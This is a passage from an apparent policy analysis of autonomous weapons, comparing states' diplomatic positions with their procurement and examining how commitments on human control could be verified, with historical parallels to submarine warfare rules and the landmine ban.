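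Blanchard writes in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that time limits on speeches, confidential policymaking and deliberate omissions strip nuance from what states say at the UN. A national position may therefore include defence ministry reservations that the speech leaves out.

China's defence ministry made a broader promise of human control than the ban its diplomats propose, and the Pentagon's directive is stricter in places than the text American diplomats would accept. This pattern in the two largest military powers is the reverse of what we would expect if ministries acted separately, since diplomats would then usually promise more restraint than the military. A common policy directed from the top could produce it, and so could a defence ministry that says what it likes because nobody can hold it to the details.

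Ukraine comes closest to the prediction, since its official position is stricter than what its defence minister described. But the defence ministry was also divided, with the head of the AI centre more guarded than the minister. Germany fits worst, because its defence ministry coordinated its definition of lethal autonomous weapons with the foreign ministry, and its AI policy treats the Paris Declaration as a commitment that the armed forces must carry out. This explanation has the least evidence for or against it, because ministries seldom publish their disagreements with each other.

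### Upgrades that no diplomat discussed

Militaries can also add autonomy in steps too small for anyone to treat as a policy decision. A brigade adds a computer to a drone so that it keeps working under jamming. The next version of the software locks on from farther away, and a later one marks anything that looks like a tank. Each change is a sensible response to a problem at the front, and no one consults the foreign ministry. The gap between what states declare and what they buy should therefore be widest where software is cheap and units buy it directly, and narrowest in large programmes with formal reviews.

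Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023), in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, trace this process in air defence back to the Second World War, when armies began to automate targeting functions. Operators now often have little time to veto a target the system has chosen. Their role has become small and harder to perform well, though no government announced this as a policy.

The process is clearest in Ukraine. *Map of Practices* (Nadibaidze, 2025) defines human agency as the capacity to understand and foresee what a system will do, to decide in time, and to act in a way that makes a difference. By that definition, a pilot who locks onto a target marked by software still decides and acts, but understands less than a pilot who found the target. The experts Nadibaidze's team consulted warned against this reduction of the human role to a veto or "nominal approval".

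Drift does not explain Ukraine's clearest contradiction, which was sending a drone that chose its own targets to Crimea, because somebody had to decide to do that. Terminal guidance did spread from the bottom up, but it breaks no Ukrainian promise.

There has been very little drift in the United States. The White House ordered a new policy on autonomy by memorandum, the Pentagon asked Congress for the money, and a Pentagon directive requires a new review when an approved weapon's algorithms change substantially. Drift may come to describe Germany better than it does now, since its drone contracts provide for years of updates.

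### Buying first and asking for rules later

A government can buy a weapon and seek rules on its use without hypocrisy. Armies that accept the duty to spare civilians also own artillery. The two-tier approach likewise assumes that some states will own the weapons it regulates. If governments had to disarm before proposing limits, they would have to do so while their rivals kept their weapons, and few would propose any.

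The objection holds for the purchase itself but is weaker on how the purchase affects the government's later position. Bode and colleagues argue that repeated practice "silently" shapes what states regard as appropriate, so that a level of human control armies have already accepted becomes the standard for new law. Their evidence is strongest on how operators' roles have changed and less direct on whether this altered what diplomats would sign. The Geneva talks provide some of that more direct evidence. China objected to Brazil's wording on the moment of attack on the grounds that armies have long owned weapons that a passing target sets off.

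Suppliers gain a stake as well. RSIS (2026) attributes the divisions between states in the expert group to two factors, defence industry interests and geopolitical tension. Germany has three makers of loitering munitions under contract. If a future protocol required a person to confirm every strike, the government would have to reassess how useful its drones were under jamming, and its suppliers would be ready to argue against the rule. The government could still accept it. States have given up weapons they owned in large numbers, but doing so took a different kind of treaty from the one now under discussion.

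### Submarines and landmines

In the First World War, German submarines sank merchant ships without warning. The naval powers tried to prevent a repetition with a rule in the London Naval Treaty of 1930, restated in a 1936 protocol. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. Nearly fifty states accepted the rule, including Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States.

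Submarines could hardly obey the rule and remain useful. They had no room for a captured crew, and on the surface they were easy targets for armed merchant ships. Germany began the war in 1939 with orders that largely followed the rule, but relaxed them within months. In August 1940 it declared a zone around Britain in which its submarines would sink ships on sight. The United States abandoned the rule hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, when its navy ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. American submarines then sank more than a thousand Japanese merchant ships.

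The Americans had spent the 1930s building long-range submarines meant mainly to fight warships, and the same boats could sink freighters once the orders changed. Drone C would likewise need only a change of setting. After the war the Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the submarine rules, but it did not base his sentence on that, partly because the British and American navies had done much the same.

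With anti-personnel mines, many states did act on what they declared. In 1996 the parties to the CCW tightened their rules on mines but could not agree on a ban. Canada and other governments then negotiated a separate treaty, concluded in 1997, that prohibits using, making, stockpiling and transferring these mines. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not. Members destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines, and the number of countries making them fell from more than fifty to about a dozen. Bode and colleagues recommend a similar route for autonomous weapons, even if the major developers do not join.

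Russia's absence from the mine ban treaty eventually mattered. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the treaty. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012, and Poland has announced that it will make them again. Ukraine, still formally a member, declared in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty does not let a state withdraw while it is at war. The security dilemma weakened a rule that had held for a quarter of a century. Fear of Russia does not fully explain the withdrawals, however, because Norway also borders Russia and stayed in.

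Mines were easier to give up than self-guiding drones are likely to be, because by the 1990s many officers thought mines were of limited value, whereas the drones are becoming more useful every year. It also helped that the treaty banned possession. Members had to stop buying mines and destroy their stocks, so a change of orders could not bring the mines back overnight. The treaty does have a small version of the drone C problem. Most mines have only one mode, but members may keep Claymore-type mines that a soldier fires by hand, and adding a tripwire makes the same mine unlawful.

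The submarine rule limited how submarines could be used but left them in service. The text on autonomous weapons also mostly limits use, now that it no longer asks states to refrain from making or transferring unlawful weapons.

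## What the gap means for verifying commitments on AI

Verifying a commitment means gathering evidence that shows other parties whether a state is keeping it. How hard this is depends mostly on whether the state promised not to build a weapon, not to field it, or to keep a human in control when using it. A broken promise to keep a human in control of a drone may leave no such evidence, since a drone that chose its own target makes the same crater as one that dived on a pilot's order. By contrast, everyone could see when navies stopped obeying the submarine rule, because merchant ships sank without warning and survivors reported it.

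### Three promises and the evidence for each

One contract for target-selection software can show that a state has broken a promise not to build autonomous weapons. Showing that a state has kept the promise is much harder, because it means establishing that no such weapon exists in any laboratory, factory or test range. Treaties on older weapons require states to declare their sites and admit inspectors. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors spent years at the gate of a Soviet factory in Votkinsk, checking that no banned missile left it. Missiles were large enough to measure and X-ray. An inspector at the gate of a drone factory would see crates of drones with cameras and small computers, and might not be able to tell a drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself from one that only completes a pilot's strike.

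A promise not to field such weapons is easier to check. An army that fields a weapon has to deliver it to units, write manuals and train crews, which involves too many people to hide easily for years. Enemies also recover weapons it has fired. The weak point is the word "field", which may not cover limited combat use such as Ukraine's reported strikes on Crimea with a self-targeting drone. A useful promise would limit how many weapons a state can have and where it can use them, for example no more than fifty test weapons and no use outside a test range.

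A promise of human control concerns how a person and a machine interact in the minutes or seconds before a strike. Drone C needs a person's approval until someone changes a setting, and its airframe, price, contract and delivery date are the same in both modes. Its wreck might show that the software had both modes, but not which one the crew used. Even a record that someone pressed the approval button would not show whether that person had looked at the target.

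Governments also disagree about when control must happen. One delegation told the GGE, according to a United Nations transcript, that constant human control seems to contradict "the very notion of autonomy" and cannot work in practice. If control can take place before launch, the evidence for it is an order that the army writes and keeps, setting an area, a time limit and a type of target. Human Rights Watch (2026) supported a draft paragraph that relied on a "responsible chain of command" to ensure that a human can assess whether an attack is legal, but outsiders could not see that assessment.

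A limit on what autonomous weapons may target would be easier to check than a rule about human control. The ICRC proposed two such limits in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). One would ban autonomous weapons triggered by the presence of a person. The other would allow the rest to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A tank remains a military object, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon finds it.

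The ICRC's reasons were humanitarian, but violations of its rules would also leave evidence, because the software needs some description of its targets. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia found a list of object types in the code of a Russian module. Finding "person" on such a list would be suspicious but not conclusive, because widely used public image collections include people as a category, and a hurried developer might never have removed it.

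### How many drones an inspector has to check

Random inspection works well for things that do not change. If 5 per cent of the drones in a large fleet break a rule, the chance that *n* random checks all land on compliant drones is 0.95^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one non-compliant drone is 1 − 0.95^*n*. With 59 checks, that is about 95 per cent. If only 1 per cent of the drones break the rule, the inspector needs 299 checks for the same confidence.

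As a rule of thumb, the number of checks an inspector needs is about three divided by the share of offenders. The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 59 checks work as well for 500,000 drones as for 5,000. In a fleet of 100 drones with five offenders, 45 checks are enough.

These figures assume that the inspector recognises every offender checked. If a check detects a forbidden mode only half the time, 59 checks of the fleet with 5 per cent offenders have a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one. The inspector needs 119 checks to get back to 95 per cent, which is still a modest amount of work for a fleet of any size.

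The calculation fails when the state can change the software. Suppose it takes ten minutes to load a new version onto a drone, and the army has 5,000 drones and 20 technicians. The technicians could convert the whole fleet in about 42 hours of work. With a few days' notice, the army could load the approved version before the inspection and the forbidden one after the inspector leaves. No drone would carry the forbidden version on the day of the visit, so the chance of finding one would be 1 − 1^*n* = 0, even if the inspector checked all 5,000.

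Surprise visits help somewhat. If the technicians have time to clean only nine of every ten offending drones, the share of offenders falls from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. In that case, 59 checks have a 26 per cent chance of finding at least one, and the inspector needs 598 checks for a 95 per cent chance. But an army at war is unlikely to admit inspectors at short notice to the units that matter most.

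How quickly a state can undo its compliance matters more than the number of checks. A state that has cut up its missiles needs months or years to build new ones, so one inspection a year may give enough warning. Removing the onboard computers from drones would delay a state much less, since Ukrainian brigades have added such computers themselves for about $100 each.

### What the Geneva text says about checking

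The set of elements adopted in September appears to contain no outside verification. The chair mentioned none when he presented the text to the September meeting and listed its main parts. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 had no inspections, no declarations and no body for states to report to. Under it, states were to review their own weapons and investigate their own incidents. The draft also encouraged them to share their practices on legal reviews voluntarily, "bearing in mind national security considerations or commercial restrictions".

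France's delegate described the text differently, listing "verification measures" among its contents, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of that meeting. The phrase may be a translation of another French term, or it may refer to the checks a state makes on its own weapons, such as tests and legal reviews.

Some states had wanted more. On 2 September, according to the United Nations, Peru said that it could accept a reference to "effective mechanisms" for investigating incidents, without the word "internal". Ukraine's delegate went further and said that the duty to suppress and investigate violations does not lie exclusively within a state's internal jurisdiction. The next day the chair cut the paragraph so that it would not interfere in internal matters. On 4 September, according to the United Nations transcript, Turkey put on record that nothing in the report requires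 states to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets".

The lack of reporting duties had already come up in January, when the chair consulted observers online. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports an objection that the draft borrowed from the treaty banning cluster munitions but left out its reporting and transparency duties. The borrowed passage was probably the one that let states keep a few unlawful weapons for training and developing countermeasures. Members of the cluster munitions treaty must report how many they keep for such purposes, but the GGE's draft would not have required states to disclose this.

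Parties to the CCW's amended protocol on mines must report every year on how they carry it out. The GGE could include a similar duty in the instrument it is to draw up by 2028. But the November agreement left open whether future measures would be legally binding, according to CNA. Reporting under a voluntary instrument would probably be voluntary too.

### Six ways to check, and how to get round them

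| Measure | What it can detect | How a state can evade it | What secrets it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to the UN on budgets and arms transfers | Large purchases and exports | Vague headings, home production, later software updates | Few, mainly the size of stocks |
| Published legal reviews | Whether lawyers examined a particular mode | Reviewing only the cautious mode, or publishing only a summary | Error rates and tactics |
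| Tamper-evident engagement records | Altered or missing records of who approved a strike | Leaving the recorder off, or automating the approval | Positions and timing of the strikes whose records it opens |
| Code or hardware attestation | Software that differs from an approved version | Adding a second computer, or hiding a mode in approved code | Little during the check, a lot when someone approves the code |
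| Incident investigation | What a weapon could do, and sometimes what it did | Refusing access, or destroying the wreck | The weapon's hardware and software |
| Voluntary exchange of practice | Contradictions between described and observed practice | Staying silent, or describing the best unit | Only what the state chooses to share |

The UN already runs two reporting systems. Governments can report their military spending each year, and since the early 1990s a Register of Conventional Arms has recorded exports and imports of major weapons. Both are voluntary, and in recent years most governments have not reported. The register also covers drones poorly. It includes missiles with a range of at least 25 kilometres and uncrewed combat aircraft, but not short-range first-person-view drones, and it is debatable where loitering munitions belong. Germany's orders from German makers would not count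 as exports or imports.

The register would be most useful for exports, because outsiders can compare the seller's report with the buyer's. According to the United Nations, Armenia told the GGE on 3 September that it would have liked the text to address transfers and the risk that weapons end up with someone other than the buyer. If the register had a new column for weapons that can select their own targets, each exporter would answer yes or no. If an exporter lied, the buyer's answer might contradict it.

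Legal reviews contain more useful information than any budget, but states rarely publish them. Ukraine's delegate observed that some states outside Additional Protocol I have effective review procedures while some parties to it have none, so membership doesn't reliably show whether a state reviews its weapons. Since 2023, Australia has convened meetings where government lawyers compare procedures. The meetings may raise standards, but they don't show how any state reviewed a particular drone.

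A published review would help most if it named the software version and modes it covered, because readers could then see when a later update had made it out of date. But publishing the full review would reveal weaknesses to an enemy. If it recorded that a drone often fails to recognise tanks under camouflage nets, for example, the enemy would know to use nets. A state could publish the version number and the list of modes and keep the error rates secret.

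### Records that an army cannot quietly change

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies record each engagement and file a digital fingerprint of the record with a treaty body. The fingerprint is a short string, often 32 bytes long, and any change to the record produces a completely different one. The army keeps the record, so the treaty body learns nothing about the engagement unless a dispute arises.

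The army could instead hand over one fingerprint a day, made by combining the day's fingerprints in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until one is left. If it made 1,000 strikes that day, it could later prove that one record was among them by releasing that record and ten fingerprints, which total 320 bytes, while keeping the other 999 records closed. If journalists have filmed a strike and the army has no record of it, the missing record is also evidence.

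The method shows that nobody has changed a record since the army lodged its fingerprint, but not that the record was true to begin with. A program could press the approval button automatically, and the log would show that every strike was approved. The recorded approval times would help to expose this, since a person does not approve every strike exactly 0.2 seconds after the proposal. However, a better program could vary the delay.

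The larger problem is that the record depends on the radio link. A strike drone destroys itself, so the record has to be kept at the ground station, and it ends when jamming cuts the connection. This hardly matters if the drone is only finishing a strike on a target the pilot already chose, but if it starts searching for a target after losing contact, the record won't include the target selection that an investigator needs to examine.

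Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security proposed a weaker version to the GGE in September. States would keep records, "such as operational logs", sufficient to reconstruct how a weapon functioned. Each state would use the records for its own investigations, and no outsider would hold a fingerprint of them. In the same debate, the United Kingdom said that "traceable" usually refers to reconstructing the data and decision logic behind an AI system's output, not to tracing a weapon back to a responsible person. It preferred to refer only to explainability. A log that allowed both kinds of tracing would have to include the operator's commands as well as the software's calculations.

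### Attestation and its limits

In attestation, a device proves which software it is running. A security chip in the drone computes a fingerprint of the software and its settings at start-up and signs it with a secret key. The inspector sends a random number for the chip to include in the signed message, so that the drone cannot replay an old answer. If the fingerprint differs from that of the approved version, someone has changed the software or its settings.

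This partly solves the inspector's problem with software updates. The drone could store a signed fingerprint of its software every time it starts, and an army that switched versions between visits would have to explain any odd or missing entries. But a crew could bypass the chip by fitting a second computer that steers the drone while the approved one sits idle, so inspectors would also need to physically check that the drone contains only one computer.

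Attestation also shifts the difficulty to approving the code. A matching fingerprint is reassuring only if someone trustworthy has examined the code and found no hidden mode. Turkey has rejected any reading of the Geneva text that would require it to share source code, and other arms makers would surely object too. Testing the drone without reading the code would avoid this objection but might miss a mode that starts only when the drone receives a particular signal or reaches particular coordinates.

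Nuclear inspectors face a related problem, because they may need to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning how it was designed. Researchers have built instruments that take a detailed measurement but display only "yes" or "no". Both sides have to trust the instrument, which is difficult when either might have tampered with it. For drones, the chip's maker also matters, because China and Russia would have little reason to trust attestation by an American chip, and the United States would have little reason to trust a Chinese one.

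### Investigations and exchanges

An investigation begins after something has gone wrong, so it cannot prevent a violation, but it can examine facts that no routine inspection would reach. The Zaporizhzhia case shows how much investigators can learn from wreckage, code and photographs, even without the attacker's cooperation. The UN panel on Libya identified the drone but not the mode it was operating in. Access to the operators' orders and logs would have helped in both cases.

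Additional Protocol I already provides for a fact-finding commission, which led an inquiry in 2017 after an ambulance of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) hit a mine in eastern Ukraine. The commission generally needs the consent of the states involved, and Russia withdrew its standing acceptance in 2019. A future protocol could ask states to accept inquiries into autonomous weapons in advance, though the September cut to the paragraph on incidents suggests that many would refuse.

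At the September meeting, the United States proposed that states voluntarily describe how they carry out their duties under IHL, and called this a "confidence building and transparency measure". India proposed a forum to discuss how states apply the agreed elements at home. A few days earlier, the United Kingdom had said that the main value of the paragraph on legal reviews lay in voluntary exchange, which could build confidence in the standards states apply.

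An exchange of this kind detects nothing by itself, since each state chooses what to say. It can still be useful, because a detailed description can be checked against later evidence. The Pentagon could report how many weapons had gone through the senior review under Directive 3000.09 in a given year, and how many waivers it had issued, without revealing any design or tactic. But the department has declined to discuss the review of particular weapons, and the law requires it to report on waivers only to Congress. Under the proposal, other governments would therefore have to trust a practice that the United States has not yet shown its own public.

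Broader promises of transparency have the same weakness. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* describes the A Coruña document as a commitment to transparency about how armed forces make decisions when they use AI in conflicts. The document is non-binding, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

### Counting chips and watching data centres

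Researchers on wider AI agreements are more optimistic about verification, mainly because they study activities on a much larger scale. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) considered rules on AI development and deployment that uses thousands of high-end chips. They described six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features built into the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. A cheater would have to defeat several at once. They also warned that engineers had not yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies.

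*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) assumed that existing chips have no secure verification features, which makes checking harder. It still found that states could check many agreements on large-scale AI. In one approach, a developer declares what its data centre computed, and a facility that both sides trust repeats a randomly chosen part of the work. If the results differ, the data centre did not do the declared work. The main obstacle is political, because states would have to give each other enough access to their data centres.

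A rough calculation shows why these methods do not carry over to drones. A mid-sized image-recognition network needs about 100 billion arithmetic operations to analyse one picture and roughly three times as many to learn from it. Training on 100,000 pictures, each shown 100 times, therefore takes about 3 × 10^18 operations. The EU's AI law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations, over three million times as many.

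A data-centre chip that sustains 3 × 10^14 operations a second could train the drone's model in under three hours. At the same speed, 10,000 such chips would need about five and a half weeks to train the large one. An agreement can require states to declare when they run 10,000 expensive chips for weeks, which is hard to hide because of the electricity and cooling the chips need. Nobody can monitor every computer that could train the drone's model, since universities, car makers and hobbyists own huge numbers of them.

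Deployment is even harder to monitor. The model might occupy about 50 megabytes, so an engineer can carry it on a memory card and copy it to any number of drones. The drones' onboard computers are commercial products made for robots and cameras. Russia obtained Nvidia's Jetson modules for its drones despite Western export controls, so controls on such common chips raise their price but don't keep them out of weapons.

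Annotated combat footage is scarce and may be harder to get than computing power, which is why Ukraine's offer to let allies train models on its images has value. A rule limiting access to such data could slow an army that has not fought recently, but it would have no further effect once a model exists.

Some military AI runs in data centres, including the large models that sift intelligence and propose targets. Chip counts and workload checks could in principle cover those systems. But a state that might open a commercial data centre to foreign inspectors would be much less willing to open the one that runs its targeting software.

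### Can anyone verify limits on autonomy?

Sceptics argue that states cannot verify limits on autonomy and should not accept limits they cannot verify. One version of this argument draws on a trade-off that *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) describes for arms control in general. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show compliance without revealing so much that it weakens the inspected state. If no level of monitoring does both, states do not reach an agreement. The trade-off seems severe for drone software, because the information that would show compliance is close to the information an enemy needs to defeat the weapon.

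The standard warning about unverified commitments is the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a very large secret weapons programme in breach of it. Much of the equipment for making biological weapons also has peaceful uses, as do the computers in drones.

Supporters of limits reply that verification can work without catching every violation. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, argued in the 1980s that verification was effective if it revealed militarily significant cheating in time to respond. A laboratory with three self-targeting drones might escape notice for years without changing the balance between two armies. An army with 50,000 of them would have trained crews, written manuals and run exercises, all of which would involve more people who might reveal the weapons.

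Simple arithmetic supports that reply, although the leak rate is invented. If each person who knows about a forbidden mode has a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one reveals it is about 5 per cent a year when 50 people know and about 63 per cent when 1,000 do. Partial transparency makes such leaks more damaging, because a government that has published its rules and review procedures cannot easily say that the leaked mode was always allowed.

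The reply is weaker when the software already includes a mode that nobody uses. If an army buys 50,000 drones that require approval, it may need only a short order and a software change to remove the requirement once a war begins. Outsiders would have almost no warning, but Nitze's standard requires that they have time to respond. The army would also take a risk by using a mode its crews had barely practised. It could reduce that risk by rehearsing, but large exercises are hard to hide from outsiders.

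Detecting a breach does little to deter cheating if other states do not respond. Transparency then mainly helps them prepare their own defences, and perhaps abandon the rule as well. For this reason, a modest agreement on reporting might be worth having even between states that do not trust each other. A strict promise of human control without any records would give false comfort to whichever side kept it.

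### What purchase records add

SIPRI's *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* argues that procurement can put commitments on responsible military AI into practice, but only if governments deliberately structure it for that purpose. According to a description of the study published by UNODA (2026), officials specify how people and machines will interact during procurement, and legal reviews also take place then. A technical requirement in a contract, such as "the weapon must not dive without an operator's command", is better evidence of human control than a diplomatic speech in Geneva.

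Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states publish clear expectations for suppliers of military AI. Outsiders could then compare a government's general rule with its tenders and ask about any tender that left the rule out. The EU's 2025 call for cheap loitering munitions required meaningful human control, which shows that such wording can be public without revealing a design.

Purchase records are also a useful check on the other measures. They can show that a state which reports no autonomous weapons has ordered thousands of image-processing modules, or that a weapon has entered service without any published review. Long before anyone recovers a wreck, they can provide evidence that a state has broken a promise not to build a weapon. They rarely show whether a state has kept a promise of human control, because the same contract covers both modes of drone C.

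Some numbers that look like evidence of autonomy, such as a high ratio of drones to crews, mean little. Strike drones are expendable, so an army with only 100 crews could use 10,000 of them in a year if each crew flew about two a week, which it could easily do one at a time. To indicate whether machines will choose the targets, the records would have to show how many drones each crew will control at once, and contracts seldom include this.

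Differences in openness cause the most serious distortion. Germany published enough about its loitering munitions for critics to argue over contract caps, test results and software clauses, while Russia classifies a large part of its spending. Ranking the two by the number of public contracts for AI-guided weapons could easily make Germany look less restrained. Comparing a state with its own earlier records is safer, as long as its publication rules and budget headings have not changed. The American drone budget did not meet that condition in 2026, when the Pentagon put much of its other drone spending into one office's budget line.
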